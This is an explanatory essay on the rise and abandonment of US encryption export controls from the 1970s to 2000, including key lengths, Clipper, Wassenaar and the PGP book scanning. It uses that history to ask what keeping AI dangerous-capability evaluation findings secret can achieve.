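# What the failure of 1990s encryption export controls predicts for keeping AI capability findings secret

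## Background: encryption keys, export licences and tests of dangerous AI capabilities

US export controls required companies and individuals to get the government's permission before sending strong encryption abroad. Until 1996 the State Department licensed encryption software under the same law as tanks and missiles, although the best-known algorithms were in print and programmers outside the United States were using them. The government dropped most of the controls in 1999 and 2000. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, and they and their governments have to decide how much of the findings to publish. Both cases raise the question of what a government or a developer can gain by restricting knowledge that others already have or could soon work out for themselves.

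### Encryption and its keys

Encryption turns a readable message into gibberish that only someone with the right key can turn back. It uses an algorithm, which is a fixed series of mathematical steps, and a key, which is a number that goes into those steps and that users can change. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, gives a toy example in *A Brief Primer on Cryptography* (1996). The cipher numbers the letters, the space and a few punctuation marks from 0 to 30, then adds 1 to each number, so that A becomes B. The algorithm is addition and the key is 1. Users could switch to a key of 7 without changing the algorithm. The cipher is weak because an eavesdropper who knows the algorithm has only 30 keys to try.

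Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper knows the encryption algorithm. Secrets about methods leak sooner or later, so the National Research Council advised judging a system by the security of its key alone and treating any secrecy of the algorithm as a bonus. An algorithm that meets this standard remains secure after its designer publishes it. The US government published one such algorithm, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which it adopted in 1977 for its own sensitive but unclassified data.

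In a secret-key, or symmetric, system, the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so the sender must first get the key to the recipient. If N people want to write to each other privately, they need N(N − 1)/2 keys, one for each pair, which comes to 4,950 keys for 100 people. In a public-key system, each person has a pair of keys. The encryption key is public, so anyone can use it to send a message that only the holder of the matching decryption key can read. The 100 people then have only 100 decryption keys to guard, one each, and don't have to meet to exchange keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described the idea in the open literature in 1976. Real systems usually combine the two, using a public key to protect the delivery of a secret key, which then protects the message.

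Key length is the number of bits in a key, and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a good cipher to a well-made combination lock. A burglar who cannot hear or feel the lock's mechanism has to try one combination after another.

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker finds the right one after about 550 billion tries on average. In late 1995 a programmable chip on a $400 card could test 30 million keys a second, so the search took about five hours. A 56-bit key, the length DES uses, has 16 more bits, so the same card would need 2^16, or 65,536, times as long, about 38 years. An attacker who spends more on chips can split the keys among them, which shortens both searches in proportion. The times below are averages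 from Blaze and colleagues, except for the 38 years, which follows from their chip speed.

| Attacker's equipment in 1995 | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| One programmable chip, $400 | 5 hours | 38 years |
| 25 programmable chips, $10,000 | 12 minutes | 1.5 years |
| Programmable chips, $300,000 | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| Custom-made chips, $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| Custom-made chips, $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

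These were calculations, but two French students had recently recovered an actual 40-bit key from Netscape, then a leading web browser, in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers. Blaze and his co-authors recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for another 20 years.

The user pays almost nothing for the longer key. Encrypting with 128 bits takes little more computing than encrypting with 40, so a maker had no technical reason to sell the weak version. Makers sold it because US policy generally limited mass-market software for export to 40-bit keys, and the weakened product became known as export-grade encryption. (Lengths for public keys run on a different scale. Attackers have shortcuts against public-key systems, which therefore need keys ten or more times as long, and the export rule that capped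 secret keys at 40 bits allowed public keys of 512.)

### What counts as an export

An export licence is a document in which the government permits a particular transaction. Under the arms rules of the 1990s, it typically named the product, the foreign recipient and the permitted uses. It also set conditions, such as a ban on passing the product on, which the exporter had to write into the sales contract. This paperwork was reasonable for a fighter aircraft but harder to apply to software. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) pointed out that approval took weeks or months, and that software makers often sold through resellers who did not know the final buyer or did not want to name them.

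The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (ITAR, 1992) counted any disclosure of technical data to a foreign person as an export, "whether in the United States or abroad". Technical data included blueprints, instructions and computer software that bore directly on an item on the arms list. A foreign person was anyone who was neither a US national nor a permanent resident. An engineer in California who opened a file of controlled encryption software for a visiting colleague from Denmark was therefore exporting it. A talk could also count as an export. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a briefing for Congress from January 2001, reports that people who discussed advances in cryptography at an American conference risked the arms-law penalties if foreigners were in the audience and the speaker had no licence. Under the 1992 rules, an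 American who flew abroad with the knowledge in her head did not make an export merely by travelling.

The Commerce Department's rules for civilian goods with military uses include the same idea, called a "deemed export". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as in force on 17 August 2026, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is an export to that person's country, and letting the person see it or hear about it can be enough. The University of Pittsburgh warns its researchers that an export can happen even if nothing leaves the laboratory. If the person has changed nationality, the arms rules count the release as an export to every country of present or past citizenship, while the Commerce rules count only the latest country, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

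Both sets of rules exempt most information once it is public. The 1992 arms rules exempted material available in bookshops or public libraries, along with scientific principles commonly taught in universities. The Commerce rules exempt published information and the results of fundamental research. Encryption software is a special case, with its own definition of export in today's Commerce rules. That definition omits the clause about disclosure to foreigners inside the United States. It does include putting the program on a website that people abroad can reach, unless the owner takes precautions against foreign downloads or the source code meets separate conditions for public release.

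### The arms rules and the dual-use rules

Diffie and Landau traced the two regimes to the early Cold War, when the United States accounted for a little more than half of the world's economy and still had wartime machinery for controlling trade. ITAR governs items on the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers. The Export Administration Regulations, or EAR, govern "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, on the Commerce Department's list. The two regimes differed greatly in severity. The mid-1990s comparison below comes from the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the same study as the primer.

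| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | Military character, whatever the buyer's purpose | Specific performance figures |
| Approval before shipping | Needed | Generally not needed |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Very specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
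| Equivalent goods from foreign suppliers | State may weigh them or not | Commerce must weigh them by law |
| Review of licensing decisions by a judge | No | Yes |

The row on foreign suppliers is the most relevant to restricting what others already hold. It concerns foreign availability, the existence of sources outside the controlling country that supply the same thing. The dual-use law required officials to consider whether a customer could buy elsewhere, because trucks, clothing and copying machines are all useful to an army, and a country that refused to sell any of them to an unfriendly customer would have little trade left. The arms law contained no such requirement, so officials could stop a sale they judged militarily unwise even if the buyer could easily find a substitute. The President moved commercial encryption to Commerce in 1996, but he made the foreign-availability provisions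 inapplicable to it.

Before then, a company that wanted its product released from arms export controls asked the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction ruling. The department generally agreed for products with 40-bit keys. For some mass-market software, the procedure was almost automatic. The department sent the vendor test data and a random key, and if the vendor's product encrypted the data correctly, the product moved to the Commerce Department's list. The transfer usually covered only the object code, which computers run and people cannot easily modify. The source code, which programmers can read and change, generally stayed on the arms list.

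The National Research Council concluded from its talks with officials that the controls had two main purposes. Neither depended on keeping an algorithm secret. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials expected to reduce their ability to intercept communications in the long run whatever they did. The second was to watch and influence the commercial market, since every vendor who wanted to export had to come to the government and explain its product.

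### Tests of dangerous AI capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful. Testers usually start from a particular harm, identify the steps a person would have to complete to cause it, and build tasks that stand in for those steps. For computer attacks, a common task is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice network with a deliberate weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters. For biology, where testers avoid carrying out the real steps, they may ask questions that a working virologist could answer but a student could not, or give volunteers a harmless laboratory task and compare those who have the model's help with those who do not.

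The next step is elicitation, the work of getting the model to perform as well as it can. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses. Testers may therefore use a version without the refusals, write better prompts, supply tools such as a command line, allow many attempts or train the model further on similar tasks. Suppose a model solves 6 of 40 hacking tasks when the tester only types in the problem, and 22 of 40 when it has a command line and ten attempts at each. Both figures are correct for their conditions, so a capability finding includes what the model did, how well it did it and what help it had. A low score is weak evidence of safety, because a more skilful tester might have got a higher score from the same model.

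Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and publish summaries in documents called system cards. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also run them, often with early access that the developer has agreed to. Independent testers, such as the non-profit METR, work under an agreement with a developer or test models that the public can use. The material from an evaluation includes the score, the tasks and scoring programs, the transcripts, anything the model made during the test, and usually a judgement on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold set beforehand.

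A developer, a tester or a government that wanted to keep some of this from the public could withhold six different things. In the hacking example they are:

1. The fact that a capability exists: that some model can break into networks of this kind at all.
2. The score: 22 of 40, and the conditions under which the model reached it.
3. The elicitation method: the prompts, tools and extra training that raised the result from 6 to 22.
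4. The test materials: the practice networks, the answer key and the scoring program.
5. The harmful outputs: the working attack code that the model wrote, or in a biology test the laboratory instructions.
6. The model itself: its weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour), or an account on the service that runs it.

Everything on this list is knowledge except the model, which is a matter of access. Nobody can take back a score or a prompt from a person who has read it, and a rival who has read neither may still learn much the same things by testing a comparable model. A customer can use the model every day without learning how its developer built it, and the developer can close the customer's account at any time. Developers of open-weight models make access irrevocable by releasing the weights for anyone to download, since nobody can recall a file from other people's machines.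 Weights are also information, because they are a file that can be copied, but they count as access here because they let their holder use the model.

The line between knowledge and access is not always clear. Attack code is knowledge, but anyone with access to a model that does not refuse can have it write the code again. The line was similarly unclear for encryption. A printed description of DES was knowledge, while a finished program gave its buyer access to encryption without any understanding of it. Source code was both, since a programmer could read it and a computer could run it after translation. The Commerce rules still depend on the medium. They do not cover a printed book of encryption source code, but BIS treats the same code on a disk as subject to control unless it qualifies for the public-release exemption. The same regulations now contain a provision on AI model weights, which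 extends to weights produced abroad on certain controlled computing hardware.

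## How the encryption controls were built and given up, 1976 to 2000

DES and public-key encryption ended the military's near-monopoly on cryptography in the mid-1970s. Papers, books and conferences followed, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, wanted some control over them. The government's model was nuclear energy, where the Department of Energy claimed that some information was secret by law as soon as anyone produced it. The NSA hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on cryptographic research and publication. According to Diffie and Landau, the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers for an opinion.

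The government then shifted its controls from papers to products. It never seriously tried to get Congress to restrict the use of encryption inside the United States, but export law achieved much of the same effect. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. It could not easily add strong encryption later for American buyers, because security has to be designed into a system from the start. Making a second, stronger version for the home market cost more, and that version had to work with the weaker one and showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior. The controls therefore kept strong encryption out of many American products, although any American could lawfully read how it worked.

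### The arms list and the 40-bit deal

The arms list covered nearly all encryption, whatever its purpose. As banks and computer networks came to depend on encryption, officials tried to separate civilian from military uses by strength. Diffie and Landau thought this was hopeless, because a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

The government made its first concession to industry in 1992, in a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Products using either of two RSA algorithms, both trade secrets, got streamlined export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month, so 40 bits gave too little protection to a company's product plans or personnel files.

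The deal also had a drawback for the NSA. An interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. While few people encrypt, encryption marks a message as interesting. Once a few percent of the world's traffic is encrypted, even weakly, the system fills its disks with messages that nobody has been able to sort. Encryption limited to 40 bits was too weak for companies, but if they used it widely, it would still be a serious nuisance for the interceptors.

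### Clipper and the 1996 report

In April 1993 the White House (1993) announced a "voluntary program" with industry to improve security and privacy, centred on the Clipper chip. The chip used a much stronger 80-bit algorithm in place of DES and had a built-in way for the government to read the traffic. Federal agencies would hold each key in separate parts, which investigators with legal authority could combine.

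The government adopted the system as a federal standard in February 1994, but it attracted few buyers. Security experts objected that a central store of users' keys created new weaknesses, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) recounts. Foreign companies had little reason to buy a product whose keys American agencies held, and criminals could avoid a voluntary system. The term "key escrow" gained a bad reputation, so officials began to use "key recovery" instead.

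Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council for a study of cryptography policy. The council convened sixteen experts from government, industry and science under Kenneth Dam, a former Deputy Secretary of State. Thirteen of them received security clearances, so officials could not easily dismiss the panel's findings by saying it had no access to the secret side of the argument. Many critics expected a panel so full of former officials to side with the administration. In the summer of 1996, after 18 months, the panel concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages. It found that the export rules hampered the use of strong encryption at home and recommended loosening them, starting with products that contained DES, which "should be easily exportable". But Diffie and Landau could see no immediate effect on policy.

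### The two-year window

Vice President Al Gore announced the administration's own plan on 1 October 1996. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list that November, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the change into effect on 30 December. The bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, ran Commerce's dual-use controls. Many of the State Department's licensing staff moved with the work, so exporters suspected that little of substance would change.

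The plan offered longer keys in exchange for key recovery. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)* (1999), a chapter of its annual report on export controls, sets out the terms:

- A company could export a product with key recovery at any key length, after a single government review.
- It could export a 56-bit product without key recovery only until 1 January 1999, and only if it submitted a business plan for developing recoverable products and a worldwide system for managing keys.

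The new rules also required a licence for Americans who knowingly helped foreigners to develop or manufacture encryption abroad, including by training them.

The exchange depended on customers and other governments wanting key recovery, and few did. American officials had pressed the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly wealthy countries, to adopt key escrow as an international standard. France and Britain supported them, but Japan's trade ministry and the Scandinavian governments objected. The OECD's guidelines of March 1997 said national policies "may" allow lawful access to keys and users should be free to choose their own encryption methods, subject to the law.

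The administration was already making exceptions. In May 1997 it allowed banks to give customers around the world home-banking software with keys of any length. In September 1998 the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) announced that companies would no longer need a recovery plan to export 56-bit products. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), the rule that followed on 31 December made this change. It also allowed exports of products with keys of 128 bits or more to banks, insurers, hospitals and online merchants in 46 countries, and to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

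Key recovery had become a much weaker requirement. The December rule gave favourable treatment to "recoverable" products such as routers and firewalls that a company's own network administrator managed, even though no outside party held a key. But the 56-bit release came too late, because customers already expected 128 bits. Long keys took no more resources to use than short ones, so customers saw no reason to accept less.

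### The Wassenaar line of December 1998

A control that only the United States enforced would send customers to foreign suppliers, so the administration also tried to persuade other governments to control encryption exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 33 member countries at the time, coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. It replaced a Cold War body through which the United States and its allies had restricted trade with the communist countries. Members agree on a common list by consensus, but each applies it through its own laws and at its own discretion.

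On 3 December 1998, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement removed controls on encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits and on mass-market hardware and software with keys of up to 64 bits. For mass-market software, the 64-bit limit was a new restriction, because the earlier list had let countries release it with keys of any length. The Bureau of Export Administration called that earlier exemption a loophole. Diffie and Landau considered the new limit a coup for the administration, since it implied that countries that had never controlled mass-market encryption would now have to.

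The agreement had large gaps. The Electronic Privacy Information Center reported that the mass-market controls would lapse after two years unless every member agreed to renew them, and that they did not cover software sent over the internet. Canada and Germany indicated they did not plan strict new limits on mass-market software. The members also refused to give key-recovery products the favourable treatment Washington wanted. In January 1999 France, which had supported the Americans at the OECD, announced that it would scrap its own escrow system and let people use encryption freely.

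### SAFE and the announcement of September 1999

Members of Congress had been introducing bills to relax the controls since 1996. The best known was the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, or SAFE. No encryption bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate in 1997 or 1998, but in 1999 SAFE moved through five House committees. The Congressional Research Service counted three, Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations, that reported the bill as a liberalization. Armed Services and Intelligence reported much more restrictive texts, so Diffie and Landau's statement that SAFE "passed" all five committees is true only in a formal sense.

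Armed Services renamed its version the Protection of National Security and Public Safety Act, and Intelligence called its the Encryption for the National Interest Act. All five committee reports were in by 23 July, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 850* (1999) went on the calendar for the full House. According to RCR Wireless' trade-press report *Encryption Bill Headed to Full House*, floor action was possible in September. Clinton's aides had promised a veto, and Diffie and Landau judged that SAFE never came close to the votes needed to override one.

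The administration announced its new policy on 16 September 1999. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), by the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and two other senior officials, proposed removing almost all export restrictions on encryption products. It would keep a technical review before sale, reports after export, and a licence requirement that would let the government block sales of strong products to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

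Clinton sent Congress a companion bill, the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act, on the same day. It would have funded an FBI centre for accessing encrypted evidence and protected the FBI's techniques from disclosure in court. Attorney General Janet Reno explained that a technique revealed in one case might be useless in the next. The government was relaxing controls on ciphers that the public already knew while seeking secrecy for methods that only it had. Congress did not enact the bill.

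### The rules of 14 January 2000

The rules in force until the end of 1999 controlled encryption programs even when they were given away to the public (Hecker, 2000, *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*). The rules also treated a program with no encryption in it as encryption software if it had a socket into which someone else could plug encryption.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) replaced this with a system that mostly ignored key length. It sorted exports by type of product and customer:

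| Product | Private customers abroad | Foreign governments | Step before export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market, up to 64 bits | No licence | No licence | One review |
| "Retail", any key length | No licence | No licence | One review |
| Other finished products, any key length | No licence | Licence | One review |
| General-purpose toolkits and unpublished source code | No licence | Licence | One review |
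| Published source code | No licence | No licence | Notice to the bureau |

For every row of the table, embargoes stayed in force on the seven countries that Washington listed as supporters of terrorism: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

For the one-time review, a company sent the bureau the product's specifications, and the bureau decided the product's category. The company could start selling to private customers 30 days after the bureau received a complete request, unless the bureau told it otherwise. The review's stated purpose was to classify products, not to delay or deny sales. But the bureau could suspend the 30-day right if it was missing information or if the review was "not proceeding in an appropriate fashion", and Diffie and Landau worried that such vague wording allowed officials to treat companies unequally. If a company later lengthened the keys in an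 approved product, it only had to certify by letter that it had changed nothing else in the encryption.

The "retail" category covered widely available products. The bureau weighed each product's functions, sales volume and distribution, how easily a customer could modify it, and how much support the seller had to provide. A help desk did not count as substantial support, but a service contract could. Under Secretary of Commerce William Reinsch had told reporters in September that reviewers could not always identify a retail product by its packaging, since all software came on diskettes. Equipment for large communications networks generally did not qualify as retail. By the end of September 2000, the bureau had classified 1,077 strong encryption products, 65 percent of them as retail, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

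Sales to government customers needed a licence unless the product was retail, mass-market or published. The distinction between government and other customers was awkward where the state owned all or part of the telephone company. The rule allowed telephone companies and internet providers to use any encryption product to serve the general public, but required a licence if they used it for a service specific to a government, such as running a private network for an agency.

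The source-code provision reversed the old position most completely. An author who published encryption source code, and did not charge royalties for commercial products made from it, only had to e-mail the bureau the web address or a copy by the time of posting. The bureau did not review the code, and the author did not have to screen out foreign downloads. Posting the code for anyone to download did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country. The author could also help foreigners working with the code, which the 1996 rules had forbidden without a licence.

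In June 2000 the European Union's Council of Ministers went further, announcing the end of encryption export controls within the EU and with close trading partners, including the United States. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000) followed on 17 July and allowed American companies to sell almost any encryption product to any customer, governments included, in the 15 EU countries and eight others, among them Japan, Australia and Poland. Companies could ship once they had notified the bureau, without waiting 30 days. Only specialised code-breaking tools still needed a licence for those countries.

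The bureau's annual reports show the change in its licensing work. US fiscal years run from October to September, so the figures for fiscal 2000 include more than three months under the old rules.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1,753 | 1,575 | 13 | 165 |
| 1999 | 1,749 | 1,517 | 20 | 212 |
| 2000 | 1,094 | 842 | 9 | 243 |

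The bureau refused about 1 percent of applications each year. The controls may have had more effect than this rate suggests, because companies that expected a refusal had reason to weaken the product first or not to apply, and neither choice appears in the table.

### Why the government gave way

The officials who announced the policy were reluctant to call it a retreat. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre said that the national security agencies had written the first draft, and he denied that corporate pressure was behind the policy. He said the old system had different rules for different countries, industries and key lengths, and that this complexity led to mistakes and security risks. Reno said in her prepared statement that the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls", but she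 answered "No" when a reporter later asked whether it relaxed restrictions.

Diffie and Landau called it a capitulation. Diffie had co-invented public-key cryptography, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in exports, so they were not detached observers. They listed more causes than the officials did, and the evidence is stronger for some of those causes than for others.

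Of the causes proposed, the two sides agree most on the growth of the internet. Diffie and Landau argued that it created a demand for encryption that nobody could ignore and made software harder to stop at a border. Cohen and colleagues likewise cited electronic commerce, new ways of distributing software and the growing quality of foreign products. The internet explains why the controls were becoming more costly and less effective, but not why they lasted until 1999. PGP, a free e-mail encryption program, had been circulating online since 1991, and the government responded in 1993 and 1996 by offering key recovery.

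Foreign supply is harder to assess, because the official view of it shifted. In its report on 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration cited a 1995 study done with the NSA and said that claims of widespread foreign availability were inaccurate. Within a year, the Cabinet officers were giving foreign competition as a reason to change policy. The bureau said in its report for 2000 that few countries could make highly sophisticated products, and in its report for 2001 that the number was growing. It still concluded in both reports that the controls could be "very effective". The law required Commerce to make a finding on that point each year, so these statements are weak evidence either way.

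Open-source software, whose source code anyone can use and change, was a separate problem. The export rules were written for finished products made by identifiable companies that could be held to a licence. They fitted badly with programs written by loose groups of volunteers in several countries, who could add encryption abroad if an American version left it out. According to the January 2000 rule, its source-code provision was partly a response to this way of working, and the bureau later admitted that controls on proprietary encryption were easier to enforce. This is the best documented of the causes, but it explains only one part of the rules.

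European distrust alone cannot explain the September 1999 announcement. In 1998 and 1999, reports to the European Parliament described Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries that monitored commercial satellite traffic. Diffie and Landau believed that the reports united European governments on the need for strong encryption. But Japan and the Scandinavian countries had resisted key escrow at the OECD before the first report came out, so the reports probably hardened an existing disagreement. European policy clearly drove the last step, since the July 2000 announcement came a month after the EU's and matched it. The US government had already promised in its January rule to act if Europe freed its own encryption trade.

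The evidence for pressure from Congress is strong but mostly circumstantial. The announcement came while SAFE was waiting for a House vote, and Diffie and Landau thought the administration acted to avoid a law that would have taken away its discretion. Hamre said that the bill would let spies export anything without surveillance, and that the Defense Department would ask for a veto. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) noted that the administration had committed a year earlier to reviewing the policy in one year, and it announced the result on the anniversary. Congress is more likely to have affected how far the review went than when it ended.

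The lawsuits may have shaped the source-code provision in particular. An appeals court had ruled in 1999 for Daniel Bernstein, who claimed a free-speech right to publish encryption code, and the government then used the new rules to argue that a rehearing was unnecessary. Officials did not mention the case in their prepared statements, so Diffie and Landau are inferring the motive.

The military's wish to buy commercial products has better support. Cohen and colleagues reported that 95 percent of the Defense Department's communications travelled over public circuits or used commercial hardware or software. If the export rules discouraged American companies from building strong encryption into ordinary products, the department would have to pay for custom ones. Hamre did not make that argument explicitly, but he did say that his department very much needed strong encryption because nobody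 operated on a larger scale in cyberspace.

Gore's presidential campaign is the weakest of the proposed causes. Diffie and Landau noted that he needed support in Silicon Valley, where the controls were unpopular. They also wrote that he made the September 1999 announcement, as he had in 1996 and 1998, but the White House transcript lists other officials, not Gore. Asked about his role, Reno recalled about two meetings with him and referred the reporter to his office. Gore plausibly had an interest in the outcome, but no document shows that it changed the policy.

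### What control remained

The government stopped limiting the strength of encryption that companies could sell to ordinary customers abroad, but kept a way of finding out what they were selling. When a reporter asked Hamre why it mattered where a product went after export, he said the department needed to understand the environment to develop its own tools. The review served the same purpose, and he complained that companies too often submitted marketing proposals instead of technical information. Both requirements could serve this purpose even if foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere.

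The licence for government customers had a narrower target. Secretary of Commerce William Daley said it was a matter of foreign policy, and Hamre interrupted, "Because we insisted on it." Diffie and Landau pointed out that national communications systems are the main target of American interception, and the rules were strictest for the equipment that protects those systems. A large router, unlike an e-mail program, comes from an identifiable manufacturer and often needs its support, so a licence could still influence who got one.

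Parts of this structure were still in force in 2026. The State Department continues to control encryption designed for military use, and Commerce continues to control commercial encryption, mostly through exceptions that let exporters ship without a licence. Companies can classify many ordinary products themselves, but some more sensitive products need a review, and some sales to governments need a licence. The terrorism embargoes now cover four countries (Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria), down from seven. Since March 2021, programmers who publish source code based on standard algorithms have not had to send the e-mail notice, which is still required for code that uses non-standard cryptography.

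## The view that restricting what is already abroad is futile

Many people who followed the encryption dispute concluded that restricting what is already available abroad is futile. Weeraman (2026) wrote in *Because We Can* that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere, so the controls "only bound American vendors" and the people abroad who bought from them. On this view, a government can punish only the people within its reach. If someone beyond its reach already has the knowledge, a foreigner can get it there at no disadvantage, and the seller who obeys the law loses a customer.

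The argument is stronger for software than for most goods. A foreign truck factory can build only so many trucks, but a single copy of a program or a published method abroad can supply everyone. Weeraman gives the example of a T-shirt he received in Sri Lanka in about 2001 with a CD of OpenBSD, a free operating system. The back of the shirt showed source code for an encryption algorithm called Blowfish. Bruce Schneier, an American, had designed and published Blowfish, and somebody in Germany had written the code. American law could have stopped Schneier from exporting a finished program, but it could not stop somebody in Germany from reading his paper and writing one.

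### PGP and the scanned book

The best-known case is PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote so that ordinary people could encrypt their e-mail. A 1991 Senate crime bill included a statement that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read the traffic. Zimmermann hurried because he wanted his program in circulation before the government could suppress it, as he explained in *Author's preface to the book* (1995).

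Zimmermann recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he sent PGP to two friends on 5 June 1991. One of them posted it to Peacenet, an internet service that political activists in many countries could reach. The other, Kelly Goen, posted it to a public discussion group on Usenet and to bulletin boards around the United States. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". The label was only advisory, though Zimmermann thought it controlled where the network sent the file.

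Volunteers from around the world offered to adapt and improve the program. In September 1992 they and Zimmermann released PGP 2.0, which ran on several kinds of computer and came in about ten languages. It is not clear how much of this he had intended, but in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) he wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world and could not admit it at the time because doing so would have helped a prosecutor prove intent.

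US Customs took an interest soon after version 2.0 came out, and federal prosecutors in California investigated for about three years whether Zimmermann had broken the arms-export law. They dropped the case on 11 January 1996 without charging him. The Zimmermann Legal Defense Fund's *Welcome to the ZLDF!* argued that everything needed to write such a program was public in every country, and that an acquaintance had exported PGP without his knowledge. The prosecutors gave no reasons, so the outcome is poor evidence that they accepted the first argument. They may have doubted that they could prove he had exported anything.

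While the investigation continued, Zimmermann turned to print. The State Department had already allowed the export of Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook containing encryption source code. But in a letter of 11 May, the State Department (1994) ruled that a disk of source code from the same book was a defence article and needed a licence. It noted that the disk's files did not match the book exactly.

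MIT Press published the complete PGP source code in 1995 as a book of about 900 pages, in a typeface that scanning software could read easily. The publisher had asked the State Department early that year to confirm that the book was exportable, and the book was on sale while it waited for an answer. It had received none by late October, according to May (1995), in *CJR returned to sender*, a message to a mailing list of encryption activists.

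The Commerce Department's rules of December 1996 exempted printed source code, but officials reserved the right to restrict code printed in a form that was easy to scan, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a free-speech case. They did not use that right when Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., published the source code of version 5.0 in June 1997, in 12 volumes totaling about 6,000 pages. Ståle Schumacher, who ran the international PGP website from Norway, bought the books with other activists and took them home to scan. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, he insisted that Zimmermann and the company had no part in it.

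The scanning software was designed for ordinary prose and made errors on nearly everything else. It turned the abbreviation "cfb" into "cib", and it mixed up tabs and spaces, which nobody could check against the paper. PGP Inc. had printed check codes so that volunteers could find bad lines, but the software misread some of those too. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (1997), by a volunteer who used the name Antonomasia, puts the number of proof-readers at about 80. Some had to work without the printed page because volunteers had mislaid parts of the paper copy. The project's own account, which Financial Cryptography (2008) reprinted, gives figures of more than 70 people and over 1,000 hours, or roughly ten minutes a page.

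On 11 August 1997, a perfect copy of the code appeared on the University of Oslo's website, according to a *PC Week* report that Farber (1997) forwarded as *Encryption detour discovered from PC week*. Shipping the same code on a disk would have been illegal.

PGP 5.0 was already available abroad when the volunteers produced their copy. Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997), an item in a newsletter for computer-security researchers, mentions an earlier copy on a Dutch site, whose owners had not claimed that the export was legal. The volunteers put in a thousand hours of work, including two months correcting misprints, to produce a lawful copy of a program that anyone could already download. This case strongly illustrates the futility view, because the rule slowed the people who obeyed it without stopping those who ignored it.

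But the story shows only that people abroad could get the program. Zimmermann wrote in 2001 that PGP was "just about the only way anyone encrypts their email", which describes its popularity among encryption programs, not how much email people encrypted. A user had to find PGP, install it and persuade his correspondents to do the same, so it spread among people who already wanted privacy enough to make that effort.

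The release of PGP may also have taught foreigners something. Zimmermann reported that Robert Morris, a retired NSA scientist, told him in 2004 that the agency had feared the source code would show many people how to write strong public-key software. This account is second-hand and came years later. The algorithms were public in 1991, but if the account is right, the skill of turning them into a good program was less common, and the futility argument applies less well to that skill.

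### The foreign-availability test

American export law already contained the futility argument, in the form of the foreign-availability test. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the Commerce Department could examine whether the countries it was trying to deny an item could get the same item from outside the United States. The foreign item had to be actually available, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that an American licence requirement would not achieve its purpose. If the department found this, it generally had to drop the requirement unless the President decided that doing so would damage national security.

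The Ninth Circuit listed four exceptions in the Commerce rules that applied to other software but not to encryption software. Other software could escape control if it was already public, came from fundamental research or teaching, was already available from foreign sources, or contained only a trace of American content. A licensing officer therefore did not have to consider a company's proof that its customer would otherwise buy the same encryption software abroad.

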